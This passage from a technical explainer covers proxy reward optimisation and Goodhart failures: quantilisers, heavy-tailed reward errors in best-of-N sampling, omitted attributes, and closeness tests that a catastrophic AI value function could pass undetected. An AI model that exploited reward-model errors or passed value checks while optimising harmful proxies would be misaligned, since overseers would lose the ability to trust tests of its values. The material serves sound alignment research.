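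Suppose that one in 10,000 of the plans people would choose causes damage of 1,000, so the expected damage is 0.1. Choosing at random from the 10% of plans that the proxy ranks highest raises this to at most 1, and choosing from the top 1% raises it to at most 10. The expected damage reaches these limits if the proxy ranks all the damaging plans near the top. A maximiser might then choose a damaging plan every time, causing damage of 1,000.

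Taylor also proved that no other method with the same limit on how much more likely any action becomes can guarantee a lower cost. If a method makes some action more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the base distribution, all the hidden cost might come from that action. If it chooses an action that the base distribution never includes, the cost has no limit.

The guarantee requires a base distribution that is safe enough on average and a limit on how much the proxy can underrate an action. Carey shows that without this limit, only imitation has a guarantee. The base distribution could then be safe on average only because large hidden benefits of some ordinary actions offset large hidden harms of the top-ranked ones. A quantiliser would keep the harms but lose the benefits that offset them.

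Repeated decisions are another problem, because an agent that chooses from the top 10% at each of ten steps can make a particular sequence of actions 10 billion times as likely. Limiting the cost over the whole process can avoid this. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* takes a similar approach to extend the method to Markov decision processes. It gives a polynomial-time algorithm for finding the policy, so finding it is not fundamentally harder than ordinary optimisation.

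Carey tested quantilisers on a driving task, a hopping robot and a pinball game, using human demonstrations as the base distribution. The quantilisers did better on all three tasks than an agent trained to maximise the proxy. The quantiliser with q = 0.01 did much better than plain imitation on the hopping task, but quantilisers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two. Pinball was the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied. The quantilisers had to learn from a limited number of demonstrations, which the theory does not account for.

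### How much correlation hard optimisation requires

Quantilisation also makes it easy to see how much error is tolerable at a given optimisation pressure. A q-quantiliser has a χ² divergence of 1/q − 1 from its base distribution, so Laidlaw and colleagues' bound applies to it. The table assumes that an agent makes a single choice and that proxy scores are normally distributed. It shows the correlation above which the bound guarantees a gain in true reward, and the corresponding Pearson distance, both measured over the base distribution.

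| Share of options selected | Average proxy gain (standard deviations) | Correlation required | Largest distance allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 1.75 | 0.811 | 0.31 |
| Top 1% | 2.67 | 0.963 | 0.14 |
| Top 0.1% | 3.37 | 0.994 | 0.05 |

As selection gets stricter, the proxy gain rises slowly, while the amount the error can contribute grows roughly with 1/√q. A proxy with a correlation of 0.9 therefore guarantees an improvement for an agent that chooses from the top 10%, but not from the top 1%. These limits assume the worst case, in which the error is concentrated in the options the proxy ranks highest. If the error were independent of the true reward and both were normally distributed, stricter selection would keep raising the expected true reward, by r standard deviations for each standard deviation of proxy gain.

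## How the number of dimensions changes the tolerable error

A distance of 0.1 between a proxy and the true reward can mean different things in 10 dimensions and in 10,000. The relevant dimensions are the independent directions in which a reward can affect the policy ordering, and a finite environment has |S|(|A| − 1) of them. Their number changes how close two unrelated rewards are likely to be, and can also change how much an agent loses at a given distance. We can calculate both effects from the definitions of D and normalised regret. The figures below for random directions, balls, cubes and simplices come from these calculations, not from published experiments.

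### How close unrelated rewards are

The cosine of the angle between two random directions in n dimensions averages 0, with a standard deviation of 1/√n. If we rotate the axes so that one direction points along the first axis, the cosine is the first coordinate of the other direction's unit vector. The squares of that vector's n coordinates add up to 1, so each square averages 1/n, which is the variance of the cosine.

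| Dimensions | Standard deviation of the cosine | D for 95% of random pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.45 to 0.89 |
| 96 | 0.10 | 0.63 to 0.77 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.70 to 0.71 |

The middle row is for the environment with 32 states and 4 actions. Karwowski and colleagues relied on this near-orthogonality when they blended pairs of random rewards to get proxies at a wide range of distances.

A cosine of 0.1 corresponds to a D of 0.67. In 10 dimensions this is unremarkable, since 38% of random pairs are at least that close. In 10,000 dimensions it is ten standard deviations from the average, and fewer than one random pair in 10²² would be as close, so it is strong evidence that the two rewards have something in common. Even so, for typical errors, optimising one reward captures only about a tenth of the possible gain in the other.

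Random directions are also a low standard for comparison. Almost everyone prefers health to illness, so any two people's reward vectors probably have a positive cosine even if they agree on nothing contentious. An AI whose reward vector has a cosine of 0.1 with a person's could be far from random and still be much further from her values than a stranger is. Distances between real people's reward vectors would be a better standard if we could measure them.

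### The same distance in a ball, a cube and a simplex

How much an agent loses at a given D depends on the shape of the feasible set, the polytope of occupancy measures. If this set were a ball, the best policy for the proxy would have a normalised regret of D² in any number of dimensions, because the calculation involves only the plane that contains the two reward vectors.

Now suppose an assistant makes n separate yes-or-no decisions for someone, and no decision affects the others. Getting decision i right gains wᵢ and getting it wrong loses wᵢ. The feasible set is then an n-dimensional cube, with one corner for each combination of answers. An agent that optimises the proxy decides each question by the sign of the proxy's weight, and

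normalised regret = (sum of |wᵢ| over the wrong decisions) / (sum of |wᵢ| over all decisions)

Suppose an agent faces 10,000 decisions, one with a weight of 1 in the true reward and 9,999 with a weight of 0.001. The small weights add up to about 10, ten times the large one. Suppose also that the proxy agrees about the large decision but puts a very slightly negative weight on each small one. An agent that optimizes the proxy gets the large decision right and the other 9,999 wrong, losing 9.999/10.999, or 91%, of the range of returns. The angle between the two rewards is still under 6°, and D is only 0.05, because the angle depends on squared weights and the small decisions account for only 1% of the sum of squares.

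The same reasoning gives a limit on the damage. A proxy that has the wrong sign on some decisions is closest to the true reward when its weights on them are almost zero. So, for angles below 90°,

sin θ ≥ √(sum of wᵢ² over the wrong decisions) / √(sum of wᵢ² over all decisions)

For any n numbers, the sum of absolute values lies between the square root of the sum of squares and √n times that root. Applying the upper bound to the wrong decisions and the lower bound to the full list gives a normalised regret of at most √n · sin θ, which is at most 2√n · D. As the small weights shrink towards zero, the regret approaches this bound, so the constant that links distance to regret can grow as √n.

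A single choice among N options gives a simplex, the shape whose corners are the options. Suppose their true values are spread evenly from −1 to 1, and the proxy matches them except that it ranks the worst option just above the best. The agent picks the worst option, so its normalised regret is 1. The sum of the squared values is about N/3, and moving one value from −1 to 1 lowers the dot product of the two vectors from N/3 to N/3 − 2. The cosine is then 1 − 6/N, and D is √(3/N). With 10,000 options, this proxy produces the maximum regret at a distance of 0.017.

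The next table shows versions of these examples in which the proxy loses exactly half the range. In the cube, one decision is worth as much as all the others together, and the proxy gets only that one right. In the simplex, the proxy puts the middle option just above the best one.

| Dimensions | D in the ball | D in the cube | D in the simplex |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| 100 | 0.71 | 0.050 | 0.084 |
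| 10,000 | 0.71 | 0.0050 | 0.0087 |

The shapes differ because D uses the straight-line length of a reward vector, while normalised regret uses the range of returns. This range is proportional to the straight-line length in a ball and to the sum of the absolute weights in a cube, and in a simplex it is the gap between the highest and lowest weights. These three measures of size can differ by factors of about √n, which is one reason the soundness constants of STARC metrics depend on the environment.

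The STARC metric that measures size by the range of returns avoids this problem. On its scale from 0 to 2, it gives 1.82 for the 10,000 decisions and about 1 for the choice in which the worst option ranks highest.

Real environments lie between these cases. If actions never affect which state comes next, each state is a separate decision and the polytope is a product of simplices. With two actions per state, this product is a box, and it is a cube if every state is also visited equally often. In the earlier example with a rare emergency, the polytope was a long, thin box. When actions affect later states, as in the kitchen example, the polytope is less regular. Only the ball gives a tolerable D that does not depend on the number of dimensions, and no finite environment with more than one dimension has a ball-shaped polytope.

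### Typical errors

These proxies are unusual because their errors are placed where they do the most harm. Suppose instead that the errors are random, with each entry of the true reward and the matching entry of the proxy drawn from a joint Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution with correlation ρ, independently of the other entries. With many entries, the cosine between the two rewards is close to ρ.

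The true reward is then ρ times the proxy plus independent noise that averages zero, once both have the same scale. The agent chooses its policy by looking only at the proxy, so on average the noise adds nothing to the return of that policy. Its expected true return is ρ times the expected best return. The worst possible return is, on average, as far below zero as the best is above it. The expected loss divided by the expected range is therefore

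(1 − ρ) / 2 = D²

The argument never mentions the shape of the feasible set. It holds for cubes, simplices and every other polytope, in any number of dimensions.

For example, if ρ is 0.9, D is 0.22. In the cube, the agent gets 14% of the decisions wrong but loses only 5% of the range, since most of its mistakes are on decisions that hardly matter. In a choice among 10,000 options, the best option is about 3.85 standard deviations above average, and the agent's choice is about 3.47 above. The agent loses little in either case at a distance of 0.22, but it lost everything at a distance of 0.017 when the single error was in the worst place.

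By the same rule, an agent whose proxy has a cosine of 0.1 with the true reward gets a tenth of the best possible gain. Its normalised regret is 0.45, compared with 0.5 for an agent with a random proxy.

The rule requires the true values to be Gaussian, as well as the errors. Suppose that, in the earlier example of 10,000 decisions with one large weight, every weight has an independent Gaussian error with a standard deviation of 0.001. D is again about 0.05, so the rule predicts a loss of 0.25%. But each error is about as large as a small weight, so the proxy has the wrong sign on 16% of the small decisions and the agent loses 14% of the range. That loss is far smaller than the earlier 91%, but it is nearly sixty times the prediction, even though the errors weren't chosen to do harm.

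### Heavy-tailed errors

Errors can also follow a heavy-tailed distribution, in which extreme values are much more common. In such a distribution, the chance of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x.

Suppose the true values of the options are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1. The errors have a standard deviation of 0.1, but they follow a Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom, whose tail falls as 1/x³. D is 0.05 regardless of the number of options. Among 10,000 options, the largest error is typically about 1.3 and the best true value is about 3.9, so the proxy still picks a good option. Among a million, the largest error is about 6 and the best true value is about 4.9. Among 100 million, the largest error is about 28 and the best true value is about 5.7. The top-scoring option is then almost certainly an ordinary one with a very large error,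 and normalised regret is about 0.5 instead of the 0.0025 expected under the Gaussian rule.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general version. They write the proxy as the true value V plus an independent error X, and select outcomes that score above a threshold on the proxy. If X is heavy-tailed (in a slightly stricter sense than the usual one) and V has a sufficiently lighter tail, the expected true value returns to its average before selection as the threshold rises. If the tail of X falls faster than every exponential and V has no upper limit, the expected true value grows without limit. When two heavy-tailed quantities have an extreme sum, usually only one of them is extreme, whereas with light tails both are likely to contribute.

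The KL penalty usually used in reinforcement learning from human feedback does not prevent this. Kwa and colleagues proved that if proxy scores are heavy-tailed under the original model, some policy has an arbitrarily high average score and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from that model. Suppose the original model scores above t with probability 1/t³. A policy that scores above 1,000 one per cent of the time raises the average by about 10 or more, with a divergence of 0.15. A policy that scores above a million once in 100,000 times also raises the average by about 10 or more, with a divergence of only 0.0003. These policies behave almost exactly like the original model, so their true value need not be any higher.

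Other limits do hold. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) consider errors whose chance of exceeding x falls roughly as exp(−xᵏ), where a smaller k means a heavier tail. The largest of n such errors grows as (log n)^(1/k). Up to a constant factor, the largest of a million is about 4 for k = 2, 14 for k = 1 and 190 for k = ½. The paper shows that limiting Rényi divergence, a family of measures that penalise rare behaviour more strongly than KL divergence does, keeps the rise in proxy reward bounded for all of these tails. The Rényi divergence of order 2 is log(1 + χ²), so the χ² penalty of Laidlaw and colleagues is closely related.

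It is less clear whether real reward models have heavy-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found scores that were mostly consistent with light tails. They also searched for token sequences with extreme scores. The highest-scoring one was about 1.9 above the average. Producing it 1% of the time would raise the average score by only about 0.02, and the sequence was so improbable that this would require a divergence of 13. Light-tailed scores suggest but do not prove that the errors are light-tailed, and no search can cover all possible sequences. Kwa and colleagues add that heavy tails are common elsewhere, for example in financial returns, so future sources of reward may have them.

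### Whether optimisation seeks out the worst errors

Light tails are enough only if the errors are independent of the true value. Kwa and colleagues think real errors depend on it, which would explain why earlier researchers saw true quality fall under heavy optimisation even though open reward models look light-tailed. In their example, the errors average zero at every level of true value. Options whose true value is within one standard deviation of the average have Gaussian errors with a standard deviation of 2, and all other options have no error. Almost every option with a very high score comes from the first group, so harder selection can never raise the average true value much beyond one standard deviation above the overall average.

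Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, worked out the limits for best-of-N sampling, in which a language model writes N answers and a reward model picks the highest-scoring one. They assume the true value has an upper and a lower bound.

| Errors in the score | True value of the chosen answer as N grows |
|---|---|
| Gaussian | Rises towards the best possible |
| Laplace (tail falls exponentially) | Levels off between the average and the best |
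| Student t (heavy-tailed) | Eventually returns to the average |
| Gaussian, largest for bad answers | Can end below the average |

In the last case, the chosen answers end up at whichever level of true value has the most variable errors. Gui and colleagues simulated this. In one of the failing cases, the reward model still ranked 82.8% of pairs correctly. With heavy-tailed errors, a higher correlation between score and true value delays the fall but does not prevent it.

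Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, studied questions with right and wrong answers. Suppose the scores of both groups are Gaussian, with averages μ_c for correct answers and μ_w for wrong ones, and standard deviations σ_c and σ_w. If correct answers score higher on average but wrong ones vary more, selection helps at first and later does harm. The best wrong answer catches up with the best correct one at roughly

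N* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²))

If the average scores for right and wrong answers differ by 1 and their standard deviations by 0.5, a reward model can safely choose between about 7 answers. If the standard deviations differ by only 0.25, it can safely choose between about 3,000. The safe number therefore depends heavily on how much more the scores vary for wrong answers.

Yano and colleagues used six public reward models to score 10,000 answers to each of many mathematics and programming problems. Correct answers had higher average scores, but the scores of wrong answers often had larger variance. This is the harmful pattern, though it does not show how many answers a user would have to generate before accuracy fell.

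Gui and colleagues measured how often accuracy falls when a reward model selects from 32 answers. They tested 13 reward models on five tasks, for a total of 65 combinations. In six of these, all on the same set of programming problems, the highest-scoring eighth of the answers was less accurate than the average answer. With one reward model, picking the highest-scoring of 32 programs instead of a random one lowered accuracy by 17 percentage points. The other 59 combinations showed no such failure, but it could still appear among thousands of answers.

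In the same data, a reward model's average accuracy, measured as the share of pairs it ranked correctly, predicted which cases would benefit from a cap on N almost as well as its accuracy among the top scores did. The two measures scored 0.972 and 0.983, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This difference is much smaller than the worst-case examples would suggest.

The spread of the top scores, which can be computed without knowing the correct answers, did worse than chance at 0.355. This is a reason for caution about methods that use only scores. In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) estimate the shape of the upper tail of the scores for each question and select less aggressively when many scores lie near the maximum. They report better results than fixed rules on mathematics, multiple-choice questions and human preferences. Gui and colleagues did not test that method, and their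 simple measure of spread differs from its estimate of the tail's shape.

Optimisation tends to select options with large positive errors, though it does not target errors as such. The harm depends on whether those errors are larger or more common among bad options, and on how many options the agent considers. In the simplex with 10,000 options, an agent that picks the best of 100 random options encounters the one overrated option only 1% of the time. For such an agent, the number of options it considers matters more than the number that exist.

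### Many small concerns or a few large ones

The cube also shows which kinds of values are most exposed to a small error. Define the effective number of concerns as

m = (sum of |wᵢ|)² / (sum of wᵢ²)

The value of m is n when all n weights are the same size, and close to 1 when one weight is far larger than the sum of all the others. The earlier reasoning gives a normalised regret of at most √(n/m) · sin θ. For the 10,000 decisions with one large weight, m is about 120 and this bound is 0.91, almost exactly the actual loss. If all 10,000 weights were equal, at most 1% of the decisions could be wrong at the same distance of 0.05, so the loss would be at most 1%.

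A person with thousands of equally important concerns is therefore fairly safe from a proxy at a small distance, at least if her concerns form a cube. So is a person with a few large concerns whose other concerns matter little even in total. The dangerous case is a mixture in which a few large concerns make up most of the sum of squares and many small ones make up most of the sum. Human values could plausibly be like that, since survival may outweigh any one of the ordinary things that make life pleasant, but perhaps not all of them together.

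For such a mixture, it matters a great deal whether the errors on the small concerns share a cause. Independent errors cost 14% in the example, and errors that all pointed the wrong way cost 91%. A shared cause is easy to imagine. If an assistant's training favours speed and every courtesy takes a little time, the proxy may be slightly against all of them. (A proxy that leaves a concern out altogether raises further problems.)

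### When preferences have few dimensions

The rewards people hold may vary in far fewer ways than the environment allows. Several methods for personalising language models assume this. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) models each user's reward as a weighted average of a few basic reward functions shared by all users, so a new user needs only a few weights. *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF* (2025) instead adjusts a common reward model for each user and requires all the adjustments to be combinations of a few patterns, so that together they form a low-rank matrix.

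Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, used two collections of human preferences, PRISM and Community Alignment, to test how many patterns the data support. They represented each answer by 4,096 numbers from inside an existing reward model, and split each user's reward into a shared part and a personal part. On Community Alignment, the full model predicted about 67% of held-out choices, compared with 64% for the existing reward model. Removing every personal part changed the accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point. For new users, learning a personal part from five comparisons made predictions slightly worse.

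By this measure, the detectable preferences have one dimension out of 4,096. The method can find personal preferences when they are strong. For artificial users with opposed tastes, a user's own reward was about 40 percentage points more accurate than another user's, and accuracy rose from 54% to 83% when the researchers added an artificial preference to PRISM. Eldagla and colleagues acknowledge that they could have missed preferences that are weaker or that the 4,096 numbers represent differently. A third of the choices remained unexplained, and nobody knows how much of that is noise.

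Eldagla and colleagues' results also weaken the earlier evidence for personalisation. With five or more basic rewards, LoRe scored about three percentage points below the original reward model on the same data. LoRe's published accuracies were higher, but its developers told Eldagla and colleagues that a bug in data preparation had affected those figures.

Rewards can have low rank across people even when each person has many concerns. If everyone had the same reward, the population's rewards would span a single direction, but that direction could still combine thousands of concerns, so low rank does not constrain the effective number m. It does reduce the number of ways one person's reward can plausibly differ from another's, which makes random directions in 4,096 dimensions an even less suitable yardstick.

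Fewer dimensions reduce the worst-case loss only if the true reward and the proxy both depend on the same k features of behaviour. A policy's return then depends only on its average features, so the feasible set has at most k dimensions. Regret depends only on the differences between points in this set, and those differences form a convex set that is symmetric about zero. Fritz John's 1948 theorem implies that any such set, after suitable stretching, is within a factor of √k of a ball. With D measured in the stretched coordinates, normalised regret is therefore at most 2√k · D, even for the worst pair of policies. For 10 features the bound is 6.3D, so a distance of 0.05 rules out a loss of more than 32%. For all 4,096 numbers the bound is 128D, so D must be below 0.008 to rule out any loss.

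The restriction helps because it excludes isolated errors. In the simplex, the proxy could overrate one option out of 10,000 and be right about the rest. A proxy that depends on 10 features cannot overrate only one option unless the features distinguish that option from the others, because changing a feature's weight also changes the score of every other option with that feature.

### The alignment dimension

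Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*, introduced an "alignment dimension". It concerns how much data a system needs to learn which answers are good, not how much error is tolerable in a reward it has already learned.

In this setting, every answer to a question is either good or bad, and the true reward belongs to a known class of rewards. A language model has at least some fixed chance of giving a good answer to each question. The learner sees labeled examples, then must pick a good answer from several the model writes for a new question.

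The alignment dimension is the largest number d of pairs of answers, each pair answering one question, for which the class leaves every possibility open. For each pair one can say which answer is good and which is bad, and for all 2ᵈ combinations of such verdicts, the class must contain a reward that agrees. Hanneke and colleagues proved that learning is possible if and only if d is finite. Up to logarithmic factors, the number of examples needed is at most proportional to

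k²(d + log(1/δ)) / ε

where k is the number of candidate answers per question, ε is the tolerated rate of bad choices, and δ is the chance that learning fails. The method learns to compare two answers, then holds a tournament among the candidates and picks the one with the most wins.

This dimension can be zero for a very rich class of rewards. Suppose every question has two possible answers, where the first is always good and the second may be good or bad, independently for each question. With infinitely many questions, no finite amount of data can determine the whole reward function. But the learner needs no data, because it can pick the first answer whenever it is available. If there are enough candidates to include a good answer and only the second is available, the second must be good.

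In the cube, each of n questions has one good and one bad answer and every combination is possible, so the two dimensions are equal and the alignment dimension is n. A larger n means the learner needs more examples, but it does not determine the loss from a given error. With equal weights, a distance of 0.05 loses at most 1% of the range whether n is 100 or 10,000.

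## Closeness tests that a catastrophic proxy can pass

Before deploying an AI, researchers might test whether its values are close enough to human values and reject it if not. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, asked how strict such a test must be to reject every AI that would ruin the world by optimising without limit. Two of the three tests they analysed compare the numbers that people and the AI assign to states of the world, and the third checks that the AI cares about everything people care about.

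### Optimisers and catastrophes

In this model, people assign a value f(x) to each possible state of the world x, and the AI assigns it a value g(x). These are utilities for a single choice among states, so the model doesn't involve reward shaping or transition probabilities.

An optimiser starts with a probability distribution over states and shifts it according to g and a number k, the optimising power. At k = 0 it changes nothing. Raising k never lowers the expected value of g, and as k grows without limit, nearly all the probability moves to states where g is close to its maximum. The Boltzmann optimiser, for example, multiplies the probability of each state by exp(k·g(x)), then rescales the probabilities so they add up to 1. Another optimiser moves directly to a state with the highest g.

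The function g is catastrophic if the expected human value falls to the lowest value of f as k grows. It is η-catastrophic if the expected human value ends up no higher than η, where η is some level below the highest value of f. Both definitions are strict because the condition must hold for every starting distribution and every optimiser. For example, if g assigns its top score to both the best state and the worst, it is not catastrophic, because some optimisers will go to the best state even though others would go to the worst.

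### Counting disagreements

The simplest test applies to a world with a finite number of states, |X|. All values lie between 0, the worst imaginable, and 1, the best. The AI passes if g differs from f in at most a fraction β of the states.

Suppose people don't value all states equally and consider none of them perfect, so f is always below 1. Cross and colleagues proved that a catastrophic AI can then pass the test if and only if β is at least 1/|X|. One such AI agrees with f on every state except the worst, which it values at 1 and therefore above all others. If β is below 1/|X|, the test doesn't allow even this one disagreement.

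Their example is a railway junction where an AI controls two switches and two trains are approaching.

| Switch settings | Human value | AI's value |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both trains turn and crash | 0 | 1 |

The AI agrees with people about three of the four states, but it still crashes the trains. A test excludes this AI only if it requires a disagreement rate below 1/4.

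With n switches there are 2ⁿ states, so a proxy that gives the wrong value only to the worst state has a disagreement rate of 2⁻ⁿ. To reject this proxy, the test must require a rate below 2⁻ⁿ, which for 20 switches is less than one in 1,048,576. Researchers who check states at random and find no disagreement need about 3/β checks to be 95% confident that the rate is below β. For 20 switches that is about three million checks, so checking every state once would be quicker.

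The harm from this one error depends on optimisation pressure. Suppose the value to humans of the other settings of the 20 switches is spread evenly from 0 to 0.9, and a Boltzmann optimiser starts with all settings equally likely. The table shows what happens as the optimiser's power grows.

| Optimising power k | Chance of the crash | Expected human value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in a million | 0.45 |
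| 10 | 1 in 43,000 | 0.80 |
| 50 | 0.6% | 0.87 |
| 100 | 65% | 0.31 |
| 150 | 99.8% | 0.002 |

Moderate optimisation nearly doubles the expected human value, but strong optimisation then destroys almost all of it. Cross and colleagues therefore favour designs that limit optimisation, such as quantilisers. A quantiliser that chose from the top 1% of settings would crash the trains less than once in 10,000 choices.

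The test can be more lenient if people consider some states perfect. If f takes at least three different values and m states have a value of 1, a catastrophic AI can pass if and only if β is at least (m + 1)/|X|. Such an AI must undervalue every perfect state, because otherwise an optimiser might settle on one, and must also overvalue a bad state. For example, if an eighth of all states are perfect, a test that allows disagreement on an eighth of all states excludes every catastrophic AI.

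Some of this leniency comes from the strict definition of catastrophe. An AI that agrees about all the perfect states but also values the crash at 1 would pass easily. It is not catastrophic by the definition, but some optimisers would choose the crash. The result also requires people to value the best settings at exactly 1. If they chose 0.999 instead, an AI could still rank the crash above those settings with a single disagreement.

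### A spike between the samples

In a continuous world, the AI's values could differ slightly from human values everywhere, so the second test has a tolerance α. The AI passes if, at a randomly drawn state, the probability that its value differs from the human value by more than α is below β. The states are points in a cube with any number of dimensions. The two value functions, f and g, are continuous and take every value from 0 to 1.

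Cross and colleagues proved that a catastrophic AI can pass this test for every f and every positive α and β, however small. Suppose the world has one dimension and f(x) = x, so that 0 is the worst state and 1 the best. Researchers sample states uniformly, with α = 0.02 and β = 0.001. We can build a catastrophic g as follows:

- Start with f, but raise all values below 0.01 to 0.01 and lower all values above 0.99 to 0.99. No value changes by more than 0.01, and no state has a value of 1 any more.
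- Add a spike at the worst state. Let g(0) = 1, and let g fall in a straight line to 0.01 at x = 0.0003.
- Add a dip to 0 at x = 0.5, reaching 0.0003 to each side, so that g still takes every value from 0 to 1.

The AI passes because the spike and the dip have a total width of only 0.0009. Yet it prefers state 0 to every other state, and state 0 is the worst for people. If β is smaller, the AI can still pass with a narrower spike and dip.

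The proof assumes that no single state has a positive probability of being in the sample. If f has only one worst state and researchers always check it, no AI that passes can be fully catastrophic. But the spike can be right next to that state, where the human value is barely above 0, so η-catastrophic AIs still pass for every η above 0.

### Caring about the right things at the wrong exchange rates

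Another kind of test checks what the AI's values depend on. Suppose human value is a continuous function of several attributes of the world, such as happiness or the number of cats, and more of any attribute is always better. The AI passes if its value function is also continuous and increasing in each of these attributes, even if it trades them off at different rates than humans do.

Cross and colleagues illustrate this with an AI that runs a restaurant on a fixed budget and whose objective depends on the number of meals and customer satisfaction. Cheaper ingredients allow more meals but lower satisfaction. To put numbers on this, suppose the budget allows any combination in which meals² + satisfaction² is at most 100, with neither negative, and the owner values meals + satisfaction.

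| What the AI maximises | Meals | Satisfaction | Value to the owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meals + satisfaction | 7.1 | 7.1 | 14.1 |
| 2 × meals + satisfaction | 8.9 | 4.5 | 13.4 |
| 10 × meals + satisfaction | 9.95 | 1.0 | 10.9 |
| 100 × meals + satisfaction | 10.0 | 0.1 | 10.1 |

All four outcomes lie on the Pareto frontier, the set of feasible points where improving one attribute means reducing another. Cross and colleagues proved that if the feasible set is bounded, an AI that passes the test can end up anywhere on this frontier. For each point, some continuous function that rises with every attribute has its only maximum there. An η-catastrophic AI can therefore pass if and only if people value some point on the frontier at η or less.

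The damage depends on how bad the worst point on the frontier is. In the table's example, the two corners are the worst points, each worth 10, so the owner loses at most 29% of the range. If customers never returned to a restaurant that left them all dissatisfied, the corner with ten units of meals might be worth almost nothing.

The test does guarantee that the AI wastes nothing. It would never leave the kitchen idle, because more meals would be better by its own standards. It also can't bring about the worst feasible state here, since ten units of meals are better than five, even with no satisfaction. Full catastrophe requires a frontier point that is not better in this way than any other feasible point, and Cross and colleagues do not consider such shapes very natural. If the attributes did not compete at all, one state would be best for all of them, and every AI that passed would choose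 it.

### Leaving a concern out

This test builds on *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021), which analyses proxies that omit some attributes entirely. In its model, the attributes together can use at most a fixed amount of resources, and each attribute has a lowest possible level.

They proved that if optimisation settles on a state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest level there. If one of them were higher, the AI could reduce it, use the freed resources to increase an attribute in the proxy, and get a higher score.

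In one of their examples, the designers of a content recommendation platform care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being. The platform's value is the sum of these four attributes, whose squares can add up to at most 100. The value is highest, at 20, when each attribute is 5. Suppose the proxy counts only revenue and engagement, and no attribute can fall below zero. Optimising the proxy then brings those two to 7.1 each and the other two to zero, for a total value of 14.1. A platform that began with 3 of each measured attribute and 6 of each omitted one would have started with a value of 18, so optimisation would make it worse.

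Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also showed when the loss can be arbitrarily large. For any level u, the feasible states worth at least u must form a compact set. Roughly, going far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either infeasible or worth less than u. Some attribute omitted from the proxy must also have a low enough minimum. Under these conditions, optimising any incomplete proxy eventually lowers human value to u or below. They proved that compactness is both necessary and sufficient for this guarantee.

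In *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), the philosopher Sven Neth considers compactness both too weak and too strong a condition. In one example, value is the sum of two non-negative quantities, happiness x and beauty y, and a state is feasible if 2ˣ + 2ʸ is at most 20. Optimising a proxy that counts only happiness leads to 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty. This lowers value from 6 to 4.25 if the world started with 3 units of each, but raises it from 4 to 4.25 if the world started with 2 of each. Compactness holds in both cases, so it does not tell us whether optimisation makes things worse than they were.

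Compactness is too strong because it excludes any utility function with a lower limit. The same failure can occur with a lower limit, for instance if one rescales x + y to lie between 0 and 1 without changing the order of the states.

Neth proposes a condition called Actual Balance. It holds if some omitted feature is currently above its lowest level, and every feasible state with that feature at its lowest level is worse than the current state. When it holds, optimising the proxy eventually makes things worse than doing nothing. In the example, the condition holds when the starting state has 3 of each but not when it has 2 of each. The condition requires only a ranking of states, so it applies whether or not utility has a lower limit.

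Actual Balance comes close to assuming its conclusion, since it states outright that losing the feature would make the world worse. But designers can still use it to ask, for each feature they omit, whether gains elsewhere could make up for losing it completely. The result concerns only the long run, and Neth notes that predicting how soon things go wrong would require assumptions about the path optimisation takes.

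One remedy is to prevent the AI from changing the omitted attributes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell showed that a suitable proxy then rises only when human value does. They also proved that human value reaches its maximum if people keep replacing the proxy with one that covers the attributes they currently care about most and least, while the AI holds the others fixed. Neth objects that this requires measuring all the attributes, and that people use proxies because they can't do so.

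### How likely such proxies are

The theorems show that a catastrophic AI can pass closeness tests, but they don't establish how often training would produce one, as Cross and colleagues acknowledge. Estimating that probability would require knowing how likely training is to produce each possible g.

If training favours simple functions, which functions it favours depends on the programming language used to define simplicity, as a follow-up post from the same project, *the probability of an event under a simplicity prior*, explains. A function's simplicity could be measured as the chance that a random string of bits, read as a program in that language, outputs the function. For example, in a language where every program outputs one particular catastrophic function unless it begins with ten zeros, that function has a probability above 99.9%. Another language could favour a harmless function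 just as strongly. A commenter on the post also doubted that learned values would be simple, because they may contain about as much information as the training data.

An earlier note on the project, *Formalizing the fragility of values*, predicted that a non-trivial fraction of the approximate values an AI might realistically acquire would be catastrophic, and that a non-trivial fraction would be fine. It observes that small changes usually have small effects, but adding a minus sign to a correct description of human values produces the worst possible outcome. Nobody has yet calculated these fractions.

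An obvious objection to the spike in the continuous test is that it is hard to see why training would produce one exactly where the world is worst. Cross and colleagues agree that the spike is not particularly natural, and they expect the most natural proxies that pass a strict test to be well aligned.

However, the spike can be wide in a world with many dimensions. In a ten-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, a ball with a radius of 0.3 spans more than half the cube's width but fills only 0.0015% of its volume. The AI's value could rise gradually over a region this wide, with a similar dip elsewhere, and still pass a uniform test with β = 0.01%.

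Realistic mistakes can also lead to the worst outcome without any spike. The agent described earlier, for example, stays one step from the prize because it is rewarded for a means as if it were an end. Marklund and colleagues proved that when reward learning from single-step comparisons causes this mistake, the agent gets the worst possible average return for any prize larger than about 1.01 (with ε = 0.01). The result covers only one small environment, so it shows that a natural error can be catastrophic but not that most are.

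### A bound on the largest difference

The first two tests fail because they allow any error at all on a small share of states. A limit on the largest error would work. Suppose that |f(x) − g(x)| ≤ ε for every state x. Let x_f be the best state for people and x_g the best state for the AI. Then:

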